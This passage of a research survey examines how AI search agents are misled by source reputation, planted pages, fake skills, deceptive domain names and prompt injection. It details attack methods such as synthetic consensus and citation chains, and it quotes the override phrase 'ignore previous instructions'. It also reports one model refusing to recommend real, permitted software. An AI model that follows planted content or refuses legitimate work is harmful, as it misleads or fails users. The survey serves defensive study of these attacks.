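| GPT-4.1-Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 18.3 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.7 | 21.1 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4 | 19.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.7 | 10.7 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

When the researchers asked only which of two outlets had higher standards, most models followed an almost fixed ranking. The names still mattered when the models had articles to read, but less. *AuthorityBench* (2026) asks models to rate a domain's authority from 0 to 9, in one version from the name alone. The gap between the columns suggests that ratings like these may not predict what an agent will choose.

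A source's name helped it most on its own subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health, but in only 19% when they were about computer vision. They chose Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. This gives someone who buys an old medical site a reason to keep it about medicine, apart from any effect on its links.

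Web addresses and social media handles usually had the same effect as the brand names they resembled, but GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by name and only 53% when it was identified by its handle, @apfactcheck. An impostor has to find an address that the model will associate with the brand, but someone who buys the real domain already has one.

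Some agents look at screenshots instead of reading a page's text. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, made images of news articles and changed only the name at the top. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much influence on the verdict as the quality of the article's sourcing, and a bare domain name had about 1.5 times as much. A named author had almost no influence. Articles with anonymous sources and sensational wording still passed as credible under names such as Reuters and the BBC.

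The wording of the question probably explains part of this. The researchers asked whether the image showed "a credible, trustworthy news source", which invites a judgement of the outlet. When they asked whether the article cited specific people, records or figures, the same model's answers depended on the text and hardly at all on the name.

### When the better-known source has the worse offer

A preference between equally good items does little harm to the user. Song and colleagues tested whether it also leads agents to choose worse items. Their 12 models ran real searches for 4,822 requests, and another model, which couldn't see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared pairs in which one item met exactly one requirement fewer than the other, counting only pairs from which the agent selected just one item.

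The agent picked the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a source the model favoured and the better one came from a source it avoided. The rate was 2% when the sources were reversed and 19% when both sources were neutral. These figures are medians across models and tasks. The items came from real websites, so differences that the judge missed, such as a fuller description, could account for some of the gap.

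Swapping the labels on the same items removes that doubt. In every model and task, a favoured source's label made the model choose an item more often, by between 2.5 points (Llama-4-Scout choosing hotels) and 64.7 points (Llama-4-Maverick choosing products). For GPT-5.6-Luna the increase was 27 points for products, 20 for hotels and 14 for papers. The effect therefore also appears in newer models, and within the Qwen and Llama families the newer models had stronger preferences.

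For nine of the eleven models in a related test, revealing only the web address, which every buyer of a domain gets, produced more than 80% of the effect of revealing the source everywhere. But the most common sources in these searches were sites such as Amazon, Walmart and Booking.com, which no attacker will buy. A lapsed charity's name would probably influence models much less, because they know less about it.

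Song and colleagues also showed that such a preference can arise when a model learns to use a name as a shortcut for quality. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, using made-up shop names. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When the name appeared on the better product in half of the examples, the models chose that shop about half the time.

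Agents rely more on a shop's name when the listings lack information the user asked for. When a user asked for a low price and neither listing gave one, some agents reasoned that the favoured shop was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the favoured shop's share of selections by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model.

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) covers other recent models. Swapping the prestige details of high- and low-ranking papers, without changing their content, changed 39.2% of recommendations across all the models tested. That figure overstates how much the models favour prestige, because only 40.9% of the changes moved towards the more prestigious paper. Raising the prestige of a single paper, which is a cleaner test, changed 12.4% of GPT-5.4's recommendations, 11.6% of Claude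 Sonnet 4.6's and 15.5% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Across all the models, 68.2% of these changes favoured the more prestigious paper.

### Asking a model to ignore the source

Khan and colleagues gave models real coverage of 3,855 news events, with an article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet for each. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets, and when the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices largely followed the names. The obvious remedy, telling the models not to be swayed by preconceived notions about news sources, did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

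Song and colleagues got a similar result. Telling five models that a shop's web address had nothing to do with its prices changed the favoured shop's share by no more than 1.3 points. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap cut that share by 7 to 23 points, but that replaces one assumption with another, which may be false.

Liao and Cao, however, reduced the outlet's influence by 89% with one sentence telling the model to judge the evidence and ignore the outlet. Their articles were either clearly well sourced or clearly badly sourced, so the model could judge by the sourcing instead of the name. The other two experiments gave models less evidence to judge by, since the news articles all came from established outlets and the products met the same requirements. If this explains the difference, an instruction will help against crude fakes but much less against a competent fake review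 on a respected domain.

### The same age in different words

An agent that can look up a domain's registration would learn the domain's age, so it matters how models weigh age. Khan and colleagues hid the names of news outlets and gave the models only one credential for each. The credential was the outlet's founding year in one version and its age in years in another. "Established in 2006" and "20 years old" state the same fact in 2026, so a model that weighed age consistently would rank the outlets identically in both versions. The models often ranked them differently, treating the two wordings as signs of different levels of prestige. Their rankings also depended on whether they were comparing the credentials alone or choosing between articles that carried them.

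Khan and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is a general preference for large numbers, which would favour old outlets when the prompt gives an age and young ones when it gives a year. But models don't treat every large number as a sign of reliability. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert found that models trusted newspapers with high circulation figures more, and that this preference disappeared when the same numbers appeared as article IDs.

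The result means that a lookup tool that returns "created in 2006" could affect an agent differently from one that returns "domain age: 20 years". The experiment used the founding dates of news outlets, not domain registration dates, so a developer would have to test the exact wording.

Other credentials gave mixed results. Models consistently preferred journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. GPT-4.1-Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but ones with more followers when choosing between articles.

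### Invented sources and contradictory facts

Experiments with real names can't fully separate how a model treats a type of source, such as newspapers, from what it has learned about a particular source, such as the BBC. Schuster and colleagues therefore created 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The tables in each pair disagreed on one detail, such as whether Sarah Kim was born in 1986 or 1987. The researchers attributed the tables to made-up government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users, then asked 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) which answer was right.

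They measured preference as:

SP = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to the answer in table A, as a share of the total for both answers. Suppose that without sources a model gives answer A a probability of 0.36 and answer B 0.54. Then P(A) is 0.36 / 0.90, or 0.40. If attributing table A to a government agency and table B to a social media user reverses those probabilities, P(A) rises to 0.60, and SP is 0.60 − 0.40, or +0.20. Subtracting the original 0.40 removes any preference for B that has nothing to do with the sources.

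The models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also preferred information from any named source to information marked as having no source.

This is almost purely presumed credibility, because none of the sources had a record. The newspaper names had an advantage just because they followed common patterns, such as a place name followed by "Herald".

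Forcing the models to choose could exaggerate such preferences, since they had no way of knowing when Sarah Kim was born. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", four of the models gave it an average probability of between 40% and 56%, and the other nine gave it 12% or less, but the ranking of sources barely changed. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives another reason to distrust multiple-choice tests: they may measure whether a model recognises a benchmark. Its tests have models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, write free answers instead.

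### Repetition against reputation

Repetition overturned the ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against social media sources in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |
| One table naming both users | 6.2 points |

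All 13 models sided with social media over the government agency when the social media table appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user and so added no evidence. When two users supported a single table, the models still sided with the agency. Repeating the text therefore affected their choice much more than the number of people supporting it.

An attacker might therefore be able to use a second page instead of a reputable domain. But the tables were exact copies, and two websites rarely match word for word, so paraphrased claims might have less effect.

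A prompt telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models. They kept a frozen copy as a "teacher" and trained a "student" to match its answers, using this measure of error:

error = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

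D measures the difference between two sets of answer probabilities, and the teacher always receives the version without repetition. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second term has four times the weight and penalises changes in the student's answer when a table appears twice.

The training used newspapers and individuals as sources, and the test used two kinds the student had not seen, government agencies and social media users. In the test against a repeated table with no source, the shift caused by repetition fell 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government agency. These figures come from fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility, in one small model that answered questions about tables.

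The method makes a model follow its original ranking of sources more consistently, whether or not that ranking is right. If the highly ranked source were a bought domain and two honest blogs contradicted it, a model trained with this method might be less likely to accept the blogs' claims.

### Judging a source and acting on the judgement

A model needs to both recognize an unreliable source and give its claims less weight. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how far claims changed models' beliefs with the reliability of the sources behind them. The correlation was only 0.089, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 none. The models' own ratings of the sources correlated more strongly with the actual ratings, at 0.41. But the models only partly followed their own ratings, with a correlation of 0.46. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims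 from false ones, but no better at weighing sources. The claims came second-hand, from a user reporting what a source had said, which may have weakened the effect of reliability.

A warning about a source may not cancel its influence. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Gemma and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions with a hint from a predictor of stated reliability. Both models moved substantially towards the predictor's answer even when the prompt described the predictor as 25% reliable, which is no better than guessing, or 0% reliable. A predictor described as 1% reliable had more influence than one described as 5% reliable, so the models evidently did not treat the number as a probability. An agent that saw "this domain has a poor record" next to a page might still accept some of the page's claims.

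In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), false claims from apparently credible outside sources swayed models far more often than the user's own belief did, and claims presented as the official output of a lookup tool were particularly influential. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give agents registration data. But most models were swayed nearly as easily when a user merely said that the tool had returned the same answer, so much of the effect seems to come from the words "lookup result".

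### Domain names that vouch for themselves

Anyone who registers a domain can put a claim about it in the name. Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026), in *ClaimMirage*, tested whether such claims affect models that screen domains for phishing. They misspelt 64 brand names and added either a claim such as "not-phishing" or "official" or a control term of the same length, such as "not-archived" or "optional". Five models made 622,080 judgements in total, each based only on the name and, in some versions, the real brand and its official domain.

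In one setting, Llama 3.3 70B raised an alert for 90.2% of names with control terms but only 44.8% of names that included a denial of danger, even though the prompt supplied the official domain for comparison. The claim "not-impersonating" had by far the largest effect. Words such as "official" often increased alerts instead. When the prompt did not supply the official domain, they raised the same model's alert rate from 32.3% to 98.0%.

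In that second setting, "not-phishing" cut alerts by 73.4 points compared with a neutral label such as "daily-record", but slightly raised them compared with "not-archived". Without the control terms, the drop could have been mistaken for an effect of the safety claim, but it came from something the two "not-" terms shared.

Defences worked for some models and not others. Gemma 3 27B almost stopped responding to the denials once it had the official domain. Splitting the name into labelled parts removed the effect for Llama when the claim was in a subdomain, but more than doubled it for Gemma 3 12B when the claim was in the main name. The effect matters for established domains too, because an owner can add any words as a subdomain for free and keep the old name.

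### Which domains a brand owns

A brand may not own a domain that contains its name. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, Mashood and Nabeel (2026) asked four models whether brands owned particular domains. They used 36 brands that phishers often imitate, with up to 50 domains that each brand owned and 50 that it didn't. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the brands.

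| Model | Memory only | Web search | Registration lookup | Both tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Nearly all the mistakes were false rejections. Working from memory, the models rejected 74% to 92% of the domains that the brands owned. With a registration lookup, they rejected between a fifth and a third, and more than 99% of their "yes" answers were correct. Web search helped little, partly because the search tool often failed.

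The same models were much better at recognising the brand in a domain name than at identifying who controls the domain. When Mashood and Nabeel asked which company a domain was associated with, the best result was 95% correct. But an answer also counted as correct if it named the brand that a lookalike domain was imitating.

The lookup results somewhat overstate how useful the tool is. The researchers identified many of the brand-owned domains by matching the owner's name in WHOIS records, and the lookup gave the models that same field. The high scores therefore show that models can read a record that names the owner clearly. Big companies often register domains under their own names, but the record for a former charity or local news site may hide the owner completely.

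### The missing test: a change of owner

None of these experiments tested a source that had changed hands. Khan and colleagues came closest when they put one outlet's name above another's article, which is roughly what readers see after a news site's new owner changes its content. But the models weren't told about the swap, so the results can't show whether they would have trusted the name less if they had known. A direct test would keep the page and domain the same and vary only whether the models see a note that the domain was sold last month. The results on stated reliability suggest that models might still trust the name too much after seeing the note, though a sale is a different kind of warning from a low score.

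The experiments also provide little evidence about the strongest current agents. Khan and colleagues and Schuster and colleagues tested mostly small models, all from 2025 or earlier. Even GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, the newest models in Song and colleagues' tests, are a generation behind the best models of December 2026. Larger models had stronger source preferences in several of these studies, so there is no particular reason to expect the problem to disappear as models get larger.

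Most of the tests also asked the model to pick from a short list. A real agent can open more pages, search again or check a claim elsewhere, and any of these might expose a false page that the model would pick from a list. Finding out whether agents take these steps requires observing complete searches, where a forged sign of authority is only one of many things on the page.

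## Experiments that plant false pages in search results

Researchers place their own software between an agent and its search engine to observe how the agent handles a false page during a complete search. When the agent sends a query, the software returns real results with one or more false pages among them. Researchers therefore don't have to publish the false pages on the live web, where they could mislead people.

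False pages have also misled chatbots outside the laboratory. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese television investigation from March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top choices.

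### The SearchGEO test

Chen and colleagues built a test system called SearchGEO and used it to test 13 models. The system contains 44 requests for a recommendation, divided equally among health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each request has a correct reference answer and an invented product or service that the attacker wants the agent to recommend. For a question about supplements for type 2 diabetes, the invented product is "GlucoBalance Pro".

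The software stores Google results for each request and for the follow-up queries an agent is likely to send. It replaces either the top result or the top three with the attacker's pages. An agent that searches for something quite different gets live results with nothing planted, so it can still find other sources. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the false pages to match the depth and tone of the real results, and people then edited out signs of machine writing.

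An attack succeeds if the agent recommends the product, even with a caveat such as "consult a professional". In 572 runs without planted pages, no agent recommended it. The table shows the average success rate across the 13 models.

| Attack | What the agent receives | Results replaced | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text with instructions | A neutral page containing commands that a browser doesn't display | 1 | 0.3% |
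| Hidden text with false facts | The same page, with invented evidence instead of commands | 1 | 2.4% |
| Misleading snippet | A snippet that praises the product, above a page that never mentions it | 1 | 1.2% |
| Forged authority | A page that looks like the work of an institution or expert | 1 | 14.2% |
| Synthetic consensus | Three different kinds of page that agree and don't mention each other | 3 | 24.8% |
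| Citation chain | An authority page, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 3 | 37.2% |

Hidden commands almost never worked. On Gemini 3 Flash, they succeeded in 2.3% of cases, while false facts hidden in the same places succeeded in 18.2%.

The overall success rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 12.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 21.2%. These averages include three attacks that hardly ever worked, so they understate the danger from the others. Synthetic consensus alone fooled Gemini 3 Flash in 73% of cases.

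The more resistant models resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that the planted pages looked coordinated, then answered from the remaining ones. GPT-5.4-mini usually searched only once, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it relied on what it already knew. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched the most, nearly five times per case, and attacks on it still succeeded 9.1% of the time.

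Success rates also varied widely by subject. Citation chains succeeded in 66% of consumer technology cases, 42% of legal cases, 23% of health cases and 18% of finance cases.

A single model wrote all the attack pages, so its style could have affected the results. The researchers checked this by having Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite a sample, and at most one of 308 results changed. But they ran the check on GPT-5.4-mini, which had rejected nearly everything, so the result is weak evidence about how the vulnerable models would have responded to different writing.

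### Synthetic consensus

An attacker who controls several sites can publish the same claim on all of them and make the sites look independent. SearchGEO's version of this attack used, for example, a review, a forum thread and a news article by different invented authors.

Chen and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of planted pages to see whether repetition or variety mattered. Extra copies of one forged authority page added little. With distinct pages, the success rate rose from 39% for one page to 55% for two and 77% for three. A single page with no other planted page to support it therefore achieved about half the success rate of three.

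This seems to conflict with Schuster and colleagues' finding that an exact copy of a table was enough to sway all 13 models. Repetition alone may have had less effect in SearchGEO because an agent there also sees at least seven real results, whereas the 13 models saw only a few contradictory tables about fictional people.

New domains cost so little that someone can easily set up several sites that agree with each other. On the real web, though, those sites would have to rank high enough to appear in search results, whereas SearchGEO puts them there automatically.

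An attacker may need only one page that ranks well. *EcoGEO* (2026) describes a network in which a single entry page, written like a buying guide, appears in the search results and links to supporting pages. Those pages repeat the same product details in the style of different sources, which makes several sources seem to agree. The agent can reach them through the links, so they don't need to rank in search. An attacker could put the entry page on an established domain and the supporting pages on cheap new sites.

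A false consensus can fail to persuade agents if enough honest pages contradict it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, tested three recent models, Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, on 20 types of product with five invented brands each. Three planted pages claimed that the third-best product was the best. The agents read at least one of these pages in every run and almost always cited one. Yet they chose the promoted product in none of 100 runs with 18 honest pages about the product type, and in only six of 100 runs with six honest pages.

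The honest pages in that test covered the attacker's product and gave it lower scores than its rivals. SearchGEO's products, by contrast, exist only on the attacker's pages, so the real results can't directly contradict the attacker's praise. An attacker therefore has an advantage when promoting something so new or obscure that nobody honest has written about it.

Luo and colleagues also got around the honest majority with a method they call agenda seeding. One planted page introduced an invented measure, such as a "Transient Load Stability Index" for portable power stations, and said that most reviews overlook it. The page didn't mention the attacker's product, and its conclusions otherwise matched those of the honest pages. Two more planted pages reported that the product led on this measure. The agents then made the product their top choice in 16% of runs with many honest pages and 28%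 of runs with few. A page like the first would fit easily on an old review site because it contains no obvious advertising.

Planted pages can mislead agents even when they are true. *Lazy Grounding* (Luo et al., 2026) reports that adding true pages that answer a slightly different question lowered search agents' accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average. A seller could similarly publish accurate pages about a product that closely matches a request but fails one important requirement, and fact-checking those pages would find no errors.

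### One false page and its position

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether one false article could outweigh several true ones. They used GPT-5 to create four imaginary worlds, containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that the agents couldn't answer from memory. The agents could search and open articles for up to 100 rounds. In the adversarial runs, the top result of the first search was a false article written for that question.

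One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law on AI agents. At least four articles on different sites gave the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that didn't exist and dismissed the lower figure as a common mistake.

The researchers asked 587 questions ten times each under both conditions:

| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it at the top |
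|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

Two smaller models got almost every question wrong, both with and without the false article. People using the same search tool on 50 of the questions scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, so the evidence needed to answer correctly was available.

Although the prompt told the agents to be sceptical and to compare several sources, they didn't investigate further when the sources disagreed. GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 tool calls per question without the false article and 6.61 with it. The models also stayed highly confident in their wrong answers.

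Shah and Ozgur tested the article only in the top position, so they can't separate the effect of its rank from the effect of its text. All six models were OpenAI models from 2025 or earlier. The websites were all invented, so the models couldn't have learned their names in training.

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has 300 test cases covering misinformation, bias, advertising, harmful output and prompt injection. In each, the agent's first search returned five real results followed by one unreliable page written by a language model. Most of the experiments took place in September 2025, on 17 models.

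The way the agent searched had a large effect on how often it gave the unsafe answer. GPT-4.1-mini gave it in 90.5% of cases when the software handed it the results of one search. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could decide when to search, and to 57.4% when it ran inside a deep research program that splits up a question and searches repeatedly. In a further test, making the model use all nine of its allowed searches, instead of letting it stop early, cut the rate from 74% to 37%. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the unsafe answer in 4.6% of cases when it could choose its own searches.

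These rates are much higher than real-world failure rates would be. Dong and colleagues kept a test case only if it had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, and they warn against reading the results as a forecast. They also estimated how often bad pages turn up without being planted, and found that content farms and similar low-quality sites made up 4.3% of 8,933 top-ranked results for typical user queries.

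Rank mattered much more in *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026), which altered one of ten search results to promote an invented brand. The altered page fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time when it ranked first, but only 1% to 4% of the time anywhere lower. However, rank made no statistically significant difference when Chen and colleagues tested synthetic consensus, in which three pages agree, on Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded in 77% of cases with the pages at the top of the results, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom.

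Rank may matter most when a lone page competes with others that answer the same question. Among well-known phones, one more brand at number eight is unlikely to stand out. Dong and colleagues asked about developments after the models' training, and the false page carried a current date, so it could stand out even in last place. If so, a buyer would need strong link authority for a crowded topic but might manage without it for a new or obscure one.

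### Answers that move without endorsing the product

An agent can absorb part of a false claim without recommending the product. To measure this, Chen and colleagues had a model score each answer from 0, for full agreement with the reference answer, to 1, for full adoption of the attacker's claim. A neutral mention of the product scores 0.25, and making it a main recommendation scores 0.75. They then calculated:

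shift = score with planted pages − score without planted pages

In a "silent shift", the score rises by at least 0.3 but the agent doesn't endorse the product. This happened in 15.0% of failed citation-chain attacks, 9.6% of failed forged-authority attacks and 8.8% of failed consensus attacks.

Some of these shifts are probably ordinary variation between runs. Hidden text and misleading snippets, which hardly ever succeeded, also produced silent shifts in about 2.5% of failed cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had eight silent shifts in 264 attacks, or 3.0%, barely above that level. Across all its cases, the planted pages made the model's answers slightly more conservative on average.

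Models were poor at detecting when an attack had affected their own answers. When attacks on consumer technology questions succeeded, the models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average, while an outside model that wasn't told about the attacks rated the same answers at 0.30. When attacks failed, the two scores were close. A second model might therefore catch some bad answers that an agent would approve when checking its own work.

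### Warnings and agent software

Chen and colleagues tried two changes on three of the more vulnerable models. In one test, they used a defence prompt to tell the agent to rank its sources by quality, check that domains were authentic, confirm claims with two or three independent sources and treat web content as potentially hostile. In the other, they ran the model inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with its standard instructions and tools. The table shows the overall attack success rates.

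| Model | No defence | Defence prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models, but not against every attack. On Gemini 3 Flash, it stopped hidden false facts completely and cut the success rate of synthetic consensus from 73% to 55%. It made almost no difference to forged authority or citation chains. A rule requiring two or three independent sources is weak here because an attacker can supply sources that appear to meet it.

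The OpenClaw software raised the success rate of forged authority from 27% to 59% on Gemini 3 Flash but halved it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A test of a model on its own may therefore poorly predict how a product built on it will behave. The researchers didn't identify which part of the software caused these changes. They also had to tell the agents to search, because MiniMax-M2.7 otherwise did so in only 0.3% of cases.

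Warnings can also backfire. In Luo and Chen's tests, a prompt urging scepticism made closed-source models recommend the fake brand more often, by an average of 24 percentage points.

### Fake skills and real software

Chen and colleagues wrote ten requests for OpenClaw skills in areas such as payroll and trading. The two most resistant models in SearchGEO failed in opposite ways when the recommended item was something to install.

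With ordinary search results, GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answers, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its skills, although OpenClaw is real. When three planted pages promoted an invented skill, Claude refused to recommend it in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it every time and gave the exact command to install it.

The GPT models also accepted fake skills outside OpenClaw. In 18 tests across three skill systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 fake skills and the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, while Claude accepted none. GPT-5.4-mini had fallen for only 0.8% of the attacks in the main test. It may have relied there on what it already knew about password managers and antivirus programs, but it had no such knowledge of skills for new software.

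Claude's perfect score of 0% in the main test also calls for some caution, because every product the attackers promoted was invented. A model that rejected every unfamiliar product would also have scored 0%, and the main test included no legitimate but little-known products that could have revealed this behaviour.

However, the evidence that Claude rejects too much is limited. When the researchers changed four requests to low-risk tasks, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking flights, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw, though it failed to give a useful answer to three of the four. It also made no false rejections in three ordinary requests about another skill system or eight about other developer tools. The risk of the tasks and the unfamiliar software may both have contributed to the false rejections.

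### Results on newer models

In September 2026, Bi and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, on 120 shopping questions. The agents searched a private collection of 72,039 real pages and 770 false ones. A search returned only titles, addresses and dates, so an agent had to open a page to read its text.

The false pages promoted invented brands at three levels of sophistication. The simplest pages only made a claim, and the next level put the claim in a natural-looking guide or ranking. The most elaborate pages added apparent support from ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback. The table shows how often agents recommended a fake brand after seeing it promoted, including weak recommendations such as "worth considering".

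| Model | Bare claim | Natural context | Apparent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse here than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in SearchGEO, but the tests differ too much to show that the newer model is worse. The results do show that a score of 0% in one test is weak evidence of how a model will do in another.

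With the most elaborate pages, a warning prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.8's rate of recommending fake brands from 51.6% to 33.3%, but GPT-5.6-sol's only from 46.8% to 42.9%. The prompt also led agents to search for and read independent evidence about the brand more often, which could have corrected them, but they did so in only 17% of cases across all ten models, up from about 2%. That share was the same at all three levels of elaborateness, yet even with the prompt, the models recommended fake brands more often when the pages were more elaborate.

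In this test, switching on reasoning lowered the rate by 9 to 20 percentage points in two models. Luo and Chen found that reasoning raised the rate by 9 and 18 points in two smaller models, which received a fixed set of pages and couldn't search again. Reasoning may help an agent that can check its suspicions, but lead an agent that can't to find reasons to believe the pages it has.

### Forged authority and inherited reputation

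SearchGEO's false pages had plausible but invented addresses, and Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled no high-authority domain. A forged journal article had academic formatting and experts with made-up credentials, but the journal had no inbound links, no registration history and no past that a model could have learned about in training. The 14.2% success rate for forged authority therefore measures how much agents trust pages that look authoritative, not what an attacker would gain from a domain that had earned its reputation under an earlier owner.

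The experiments that swap source names suggest that the same page would be more persuasive under a familiar name, though few domains for sale have such a name.

Luo and Chen came closer to testing this. They took real search results for 225 products and replaced the main brand in the top three pages with an invented one. Each page kept its original address, source and rank, as if a trusted site had begun to recommend a fake product. The 12 models recommended the fake brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases.

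The order of the models was almost the reverse of SearchGEO's. Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model in SearchGEO, had the lowest rate at 13.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had resisted every attack in SearchGEO, had a rate of 49.8%. The real addresses may have made the pages more convincing to Claude. But the altered pages were also ordinary reviews with a different name in them, so they contained fewer signs of a coordinated campaign, and the models couldn't search for other evidence. Language is a less likely explanation because, although the main test was in Chinese, eight of the 12 models had similar rates in a smaller English version.

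Every altered page kept its real address, so the study can't measure how much the address contributed. That would require also showing the models the same text at an unknown address.

In another version, the researchers replaced a page's entire text with a fake review and kept the address on the same domain, much as a new owner might. This fooled 11 of the 12 models (all but Claude Sonnet 4.6) more often than changing the brand name did.

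Models were most vulnerable on subjects where they had learned few brands. On average, the brand swap succeeded in 82% of restaurant cases but only 23% of phone and computer cases. A bought local news or restaurant site might therefore be more useful to an attacker than a technology site with the same link authority.

An attacker may be able to use a page's existing search rank without buying or controlling the site. More than half of the top-ranked pages in Luo and Chen's searches were on forums, blogs and other sites where any account holder can write. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tests an attack that adds text to such a page, for example as a comment on a popular Reddit thread that research agents already find. According to Luo and colleagues, an addition of about 13 words reached three open-source research agents in 57% to 76% of runs, and their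 reports cited it in 38% to 51%.

That test used a simulation, as did the others that planted false evidence for research agents. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of search and research agents and found none that had carried out such an attack from start to finish on a commercial deep research product.

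## Prompt injection on reputable-looking sites: web scans and attack tests

Most of the planted pages in those experiments contained false claims rather than instructions for the agent to obey. A site's good reputation does little to protect an agent from such instructions, which are known as indirect prompt injections. Reputation applies to the whole site, but a hostile instruction can be a single sentence on one page, written by someone other than the people who earned that reputation.

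A new owner may have taken over the domain, perhaps after it lapsed. Antipov reports that search engines still list some lapsed domains. A hacker may have added text without the owner noticing, as probably happened to the lawyer's site that ChatGPT cited for online slots. A stranger may have written part of the page, such as a comment or a job advert. Honest owners also plant instructions, for example to annoy companies that collect web text for AI training.

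### Who writes instructions for AI on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how common prompt injection is on the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases, mostly variations on "ignore previous instructions". They also searched Censys and Shodan, which catalogue internet-connected servers. After removing tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches, they had 15,387 confirmed instances.

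Of these, 12,075 came from Common Crawl, on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The researchers also worked out who had introduced the text in this group. A host in the table is a full server name, such as shop.example.com.

| Who introduced the instruction | Instances | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 (63%) |
| A third party, in a listing such as a job advert | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 (9%) |
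| A user, in a comment or post | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 (28%) |

User comments account for a small share of instances but more than a quarter of the affected hosts. The shares differ because an operator can put the same line on every page of a site. In the full dataset, one instruction to tell a story appeared on 1,463 pages across two hosts.

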